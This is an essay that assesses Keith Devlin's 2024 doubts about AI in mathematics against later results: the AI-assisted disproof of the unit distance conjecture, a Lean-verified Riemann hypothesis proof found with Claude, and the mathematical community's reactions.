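Nick Cammarata of the startup Goodfire is more hopeful. His *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argues that researchers can now understand most neurons in even the largest models, though he calls this a working hypothesis. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, quotes two sceptics. Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings. Even if Cammarata is right, nobody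 had that understanding when Devlin claimed it in 2024.

### Does finding a proof take understanding?

Even if Devlin is right that LLMs understand nothing, his conclusion doesn't follow. In steps 1 to 4, Devlin argues that people and LLMs work differently. To reach step 5, he also needs the premise that some discoveries are possible only by working the way people do. He gives no separate argument for this premise, and he didn't make a similar assumption about chess, where he accepted that computers do well without playing in the human sense.

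Devlin's remarks about mistakes also make the missing premise harder to defend. He conceded that LLMs can produce total nonsense, but thought this "not a big problem" in mathematics, because people can detect the errors and "it's usually pretty clear cut". If so, an LLM does not have to be reliable to be useful. Suppose that each attempt at a proof has a probability p of being correct, that the attempts are independent, and that a checker catches every error. Then the chance of finding at least one correct proof in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in a thousand, 5,000 attempts have a better than 99% chance of success.

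Real attempts are not independent, since a model tends to repeat its mistakes, and people do not want to read 5,000 proofs. Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* reports that the mathematician Terence Tao finds AI proofs frustrating to read because they can spend pages on the obvious and then rush through the hardest part. Devlin's remark about clear-cut errors is also too optimistic when the reader is human. In a 2019 column, he considered defining proofs as "stories that convince suitably qualified others", and people can find a story convincing when it is wrong. A proof assistant removes most of these problems if someone has stated the theorem correctly in its language.

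A more serious limit of the calculation is that p might be practically zero. If a proof depends on an idea that the model will never produce, more attempts will not help. So Devlin could still be right about some theorems, but he would have to show that their proofs need such an idea and that only grounded thinkers can have it.

### Where grounding might still matter

The best reply on Devlin's behalf is that grounding matters less for proving theorems than for choosing questions and forming concepts. His history of number supports this. Seventeenth-century mathematicians could already calculate with negative quantities, but they lacked a concept of number that made sense of these calculations, and their successors took more than two centuries to settle on one. A proof assistant would not have helped much, because it checks whether a proof follows from given definitions, and mathematicians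 were still working out what the definitions should be. According to Devlin, they found workable axioms by studying how people had used numbers.

Some people who take AI's mathematical results seriously make a similar distinction. The August 2026 essay *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics*, from Schneier on Security, says that AI models are creative in some ways but have "not yet developed conceptually new theories or structures". Its two authors guess, though, that this will change "sooner rather than later".

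Benjamin Collas, a mathematician at Kyoto, goes further in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), arguing that theorems and proofs were always the residue of mathematical work and that its real product is human understanding. Devlin comes close to this when he calls mathematics a "semantic enterprise" of creatures who want to understand the world and one another. On this view, machines cannot replace mathematicians because nobody else can do their understanding for them. But this is a view about the purpose of mathematics, and it leaves open whether people or machines will prove future theorems.

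The more modest claim about concepts makes a prediction, but it is less well supported than it first appears. Mathematicians replaced the old concept of number because they needed a better one for algebra and calculus, and that need is visible in mathematical texts, which an LLM can use. Devlin also has doubts about tracing the most abstract mathematics back to everyday experience. In his February 2024 column, he praised *Where Mathematics Comes From*, by George Lakoff and Rafael Núñez, as largely a continuation of his own work on how language and mathematics relate to the world. But he disagreed with their account of modern mathematics involving the infinite, the subject he knew best.

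The reply also does little to support his chosen example, the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann had already asked the question, using concepts that were in textbooks long before LLMs existed. The hypothesis would be a good example only if proving it required a new concept that the existing literature could not suggest. In March 2024 nobody knew whether it did, so Devlin could claim no more than "may be".

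## How have his claims fared against AI's later results in mathematics?

AI went from school competitions to the Riemann hypothesis in sixteen months:

- **July 2025:** Experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils.
- **February 2026:** AI systems solved more than half of the ten questions in First Proof, which mathematicians had taken from their own unpublished research.
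- **May 2026:** An OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős made in 1946. Quanta Magazine (2026) calls this the first historically significant proof by an AI model.
- **July 2026:** Claude, the model made by Anthropic, found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem in algebra from 1939 whose fall Fortune (2026) reported.
- **September 2026:** OpenAI solved the Navier-Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow. It is one of the seven Millennium Problems, each with a prize of a million dollars.
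- **October 2026:** OpenAI released 706 significant results at once, by the count in Williams (2026), *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.
- **20 November 2026:** Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude.

### An original theorem

In March 2024, Devlin thought it "perhaps highly unlikely" that an LLM would produce an original result. Within about two years, one had produced such a result on the unit distance conjecture, and Devlin wrote a column about it.

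The problem asks how many pairs among N points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine points spaced one unit apart in a row give 8 such pairs, and a three-by-three grid gives 12. Call the largest possible number g(N). Erdős showed that a carefully scaled grid gives more than N^(1 + c/log log N) pairs for some constant c > 0, which grows only slightly faster than N. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for every ε > 0, g(N) is at most a fixed multiple of N^(1+ε).

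OpenAI's model found arrangements that break this bound when ε is about 6.24 × 10⁻³⁸. The gain is tiny, since N^ε reaches 2 only when N has about 5 × 10³⁶ digits, but the conjecture ruled out any gain of this kind. The mathematician Will Sawin soon raised ε to 0.014, so N needs only 22 digits for N^ε to reach 2. The model had built a lattice in a higher-dimensional space, with symmetries that create many equal distances, and then flattened it onto the plane. Physics World reports that, according to OpenAI, the ideas came from algebraic number theory, which is far from elementary geometry.

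In *AI solves an 80 year-old Erdős problem*, Devlin called the result "a real mathematical discovery" that a leading journal would have published if a person had made it. He added that the LLM was "of course" working with ideas that mathematicians had already explored. He thought it succeeded because it assumed that Erdős was wrong and was "willing to put in the considerable effort" of trying known approaches until one worked. He used the word "willing" even though he had warned readers in 2023 about crediting chatbots with minds. He did not mention his earlier forecast.

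His explanation is fair, but it doesn't distinguish the model from people, who also make most of their discoveries with known ideas. According to Quanta, nobody had successfully applied these ideas to this problem before.

This column is much more informative than his other remarks on the subject since March 2024. In *It was thirty years ago today …*, Devlin (2026) only pointed readers to his March 1996 essay on AI and mathematics, which he thought particularly relevant today. The Erdős column came out about six months before the Riemann proof, so it does not cover his view of the proof.

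### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function is ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, where s is a complex number with real part above 1. Mathematicians extend it to every other complex number except s = 1. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the Riemann hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2.

*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that this matters because the zeros determine how far the number of primes can stray from its expected value, and the hypothesis gives the best possible bound on that error. The usual estimate for the number of primes up to one million is 78,628, and the true number is 78,498. If the hypothesis holds, the error for primes up to x grows no faster than about √x · ln x.

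Alpöge started from an analogy with "function fields", where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Mathematicians had long ago proved a version of the hypothesis for these. One proof, by Sergei Stepanov, uses a function that has a zero of high order, or "multiplicity", at every point to be counted, as x³ has a zero of multiplicity 3 at 0. The function's degree limits its total number of zeros, counted with multiplicity, so there cannot be many points. But multiplicity depends on derivatives, and there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number.

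Alpöge writes that the plan to combine two ideas from a simplified setting was his, and that he guided the work to the corresponding real setting. Claude then, he writes, "far outpaced me near the finish line". The approach they found replaces multiplicity with a chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. Each lift substitutes for one more order of vanishing. For a weighted count of primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of length √X, which would mean a thousand lifts for primes up to a million. Alpöge thought this suggestion alone would astonish other mathematicians.

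The timeline in Alpöge's note, which runs from 6 October to 16 November, is only a rough guide to who did what, because Claude compiled it and Alpöge warns that his descriptions of the parts he knows least may make no sense. He also works for the company that sells Claude, but he has little reason to understate his own part in solving a problem he had planned to work on since he was a student.

He released the proof only in Lean, as about 17 million lines of code. Within a day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expressed "full confidence" in it. Volunteers had used two independent tools to confirm that the code's final theorem exactly matched the statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. They had then run the proof through several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proved never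 to accept a false proof.

Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and found no errors. He records in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the code also proves a more general version of the hypothesis. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines, which passed the same kinds of check.

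There is still no complete proof that a person can read. Alpöge generated an ordinary written version of more than 250,000 pages and decided not to post such "slop". Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen simpler statements, but does not prove any of the thirteen outright. Mathematicians therefore know that the hypothesis is true but do not yet have a good grasp of why.

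### What changed in training

Devlin's premise that nothing in an LLM's training is designed to seek truth does not hold for the reinforcement learning developers have since added.

In this kind of training, the model makes many attempts at a problem with a known answer. A program checks each final answer, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters to make the successful attempts more probable. The Chinese company DeepSeek documented the method in 2025 for its model R1. An experimental version learned to reason this way without worked examples, and its score on problems from an American mathematics competition rose from about 16% to over 70%.

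The model's attempts also became much longer during training. It learned to try an approach, check it, and go back if it had failed, because attempts that did this reached the right answer more often. It still writes one token at a time, but a long attempt lets it write out intermediate steps.

Rewarding a model for its final answer can reward bad reasoning, which sometimes leads to a correct answer. Proof assistants can remove this problem because they check every step. They can also give a model feedback on a theorem when nobody has a proof to compare its attempt with. OpenAI and Anthropic publish less about their training than DeepSeek does, so it is hard to say how much each technique contributed to the results of 2026.

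All this undermines Devlin's use of the contrast between imitation and innovation. A model that is rewarded for being right can learn methods that are rare in human writing, or absent from it. This is a narrow notion of truth, because the reward covers only what a program can check. The training also doesn't ground the model's concepts, but the results suggest that grounding matters less for proving theorems than Devlin thought.

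### Homework, trust and mathematical software

Devlin was wrong about homework. Novices still can't tell ChatGPT's right answers from its wrong ones, but this hardly matters if nearly all the answers are right, as they probably are for school exercises, which are much easier than olympiad problems.

Devlin called ChatGPT "a recipe for disaster" for people who do not know the field. Nature reports that Liam Price, who has no formal training in mathematics and has not been to university, later used it to solve Erdős problem 1196. The proof's strategy surprised specialists, and one reaction in Physics World was to call the proof a "Book Proof", after the imaginary book in which Erdős said God keeps the most elegant proofs.

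His warning that users cannot simply trust the output has held up better. Claude could still be confidently wrong in November 2026. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes someone asking Claude how likely a proof of the hypothesis was within a 40-day window. Claude put the probability at 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated".

But people can trust the output once a proof assistant has checked it, without trusting the model. Some mathematicians resist this. The set theorist Asaf Karagila did not read ChatGPT's Lean proof about the Partition Principle, a question in set theory, and did not intend to. Karagila then wrote a post entitled "Why I don't trust Lean code from AI" (Karagila, 2026, *Blog posts from 2026*). Such distrust has little basis for the Riemann hypothesis, because experts had already vetted the formal statement,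 but a more obscure theorem may have no vetted statement.

Devlin's best prediction was that LLMs would become powerful in combination with mathematical software. But he wrongly imagined the LLM as a front end to a program that did the mathematics. In the Riemann proof, the LLM did much of the mathematics, and the software checked it.

He was also right that LLMs would find connections that people had missed. Scientific American reports that AI tools helped get about 100 Erdős problems marked as solved in the months after October 2025, mostly by finding solutions already in the literature. This is close to his idea of a dating app for mathematicians. Keith Carne, a retired Cambridge mathematician, told the Taipei Times (2026) that a computer can look at how 20 mathematicians approached a problem and have an advantage over all of them. In the unit distance proof, such a connection was a large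 part of the discovery.

### Does the Riemann proof refute him?

Devlin's example of a problem that people might solve but AI could not has failed, because AI helped solve it before people did so alone. Alessandro Masullo has drafted a proof of more than 900 pages without AI, but Mowshowitz reports that Masullo himself says it is far from ready.

Devlin had hedged his claims, and better-informed people also underestimated AI. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. According to Williams, professional-level forecasters gave only a 10% chance that another Millennium Problem would be solved by the end of 2026. As late as August, Schneier and Rafi (2026) wrote in *AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* that AI models were "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians".

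The proof can also be read more favourably to Devlin, as fitting his other guess of March 2024, that LLMs would soon *help* people work on the hypothesis. A mathematician chose the analogy with function fields and guided the early search. David Bessis, a mathematician who writes about mathematical intuition, thinks this sort of work is often the hard part. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, he recalls a theorem of his own that was straightforward to state and prove once he had the right definitions. The difficulty was sensing that there should be "something like" it. In the Riemann case, though, Alpöge credits Claude with many of the surprises, so the human work was not the only hard part.

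Devlin could also reply with the definition of proof he considered in his 2019 column, a story that convinces qualified people. Such people are convinced of the Riemann hypothesis, but the checkers convinced them, and nobody has followed the whole story. By this definition, Alpöge and Claude have established the theorem but not quite finished the proof, and Rubinstein's guide is an attempt to finish it.

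The reply is somewhat persuasive as a view of what mathematicians want from a proof. But it doesn't make the prediction correct, because Devlin had asked whether AI could *solve* the problem, and a valid formal proof solves it. The story that the proof lacks may also come soon, since the proof shrank to less than a hundredth of its length in five days, with Claude's help.

His claim that machines do not understand is harder to judge. In *The Tool/Weapon Duality of Mathematics*, another 2026 column, Devlin still distinguishes syntax from meaning, as he did in the 1980s, although he applies the distinction there to Claude Shannon's theory of information, not to LLMs. Many researchers agree that the machines are different from people. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, for example, argues in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) that AI does not "think"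 or "reason" as people do.

If Devlin is right that Claude understands nothing, Alpöge could have supplied the understanding for the early part of the proof but not for all of it, because he admits to "little mastery" of some of the mathematics that Claude used later. Long stretches of one of the hardest proofs ever found would then have come about without anyone understanding them. Devlin can accept this and still claim that machines don't understand mathematics. But he can no longer use that claim to predict which theorems are beyond them, unless he can say what the next example requires that the Riemann hypothesis did not.

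Devlin might say that some problems need a new concept. Tao said in March 2026 that mathematicians prize problems like this one partly because they expect a solution to require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Alpöge's description sounds more like a new connection, but Williams reports that the proof is still too long and rough for anyone to know how much of it is new.

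### Assistants, spectators and shepherds

Devlin's idea of complementarity fits some of these results well. The unit distance proof began with a machine, and people cleaned it up and greatly improved the bound. For the Riemann proof, a person made the plan and a machine carried it out. Part of the inspiration also came from a machine, since Alpöge had noticed that an argument OpenAI released in October was Stepanov's method without the multiplicity.

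Other results involved less human guidance. In at least two cases, according to Scientific American, an LLM constructed an original proof for an unsolved Erdős problem "with little input from a human". TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model may have solved the Navier-Stokes problem, using millions of dollars' worth of computing power. People still chose the problems and paid for the computers, but that is less of a partnership than the "symbiotic" one Devlin described with his car and his bicycle.

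Another worry is that people will end up serving the machine. Chess players call a person assisted by a computer a "centaur", and the writer Cory Doctorow calls a person who assists a computer a "reverse centaur". Fortune describes mathematicians as "relegated to the role of shepherd". Kirwin Hampshire, a doctoral student quoted by the Taipei Times, wrote of a "spiritual crisis" as mathematicians became mere spectators. Rubinstein's guide could be an example of a person assisting a machine, since he is working to explain its output, but he chose to do it, used AI to help, and is doing it so that people can understand the proof. Mathematicians would be closer to Doctorow's reverse centaurs if they spent their days checking proofs that didn't interest them because an AI company needed them checked.

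Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI*, treat AI as the latest in a long line of human tools and argue that its development should remain centred on people. This is close to Devlin's view, but they are recommending how to use AI, whereas Devlin also predicted that people and AI would complement each other. That prediction has become less accurate as AI has come to do mathematics with less human help.

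The recommendation has gained supporters. In September 2026, 25 Fields medallists, including Tao, signed a declaration against what Scientific American called "the AI invasion of their discipline". They accepted that AI could solve major problems, but said that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. One medallist, Hugo Duminil-Copin, had written two weeks earlier that frontier models were "far better than I am in many mathematical tasks". In *Care for a little more AI?* (2026), he nevertheless questioned whether mathematics needs a rapid proliferation of AI-generated proofs.

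Matthew Baker (2026) extends Devlin's complaint about school examinations to research. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, he observes that proving important theorems used to be inseparable from thinking like a mathematician and training students to do so, and that mathematicians had let one stand in for the other.

András Juhász of Oxford argues in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that mathematicians should preserve people's ability to understand and explore mathematics, but should not keep problems unsolved just to protect a familiar way of working. If he is right, the Riemann proof is a gain for Devlin's "semantic enterprise" as long as people come to understand it.
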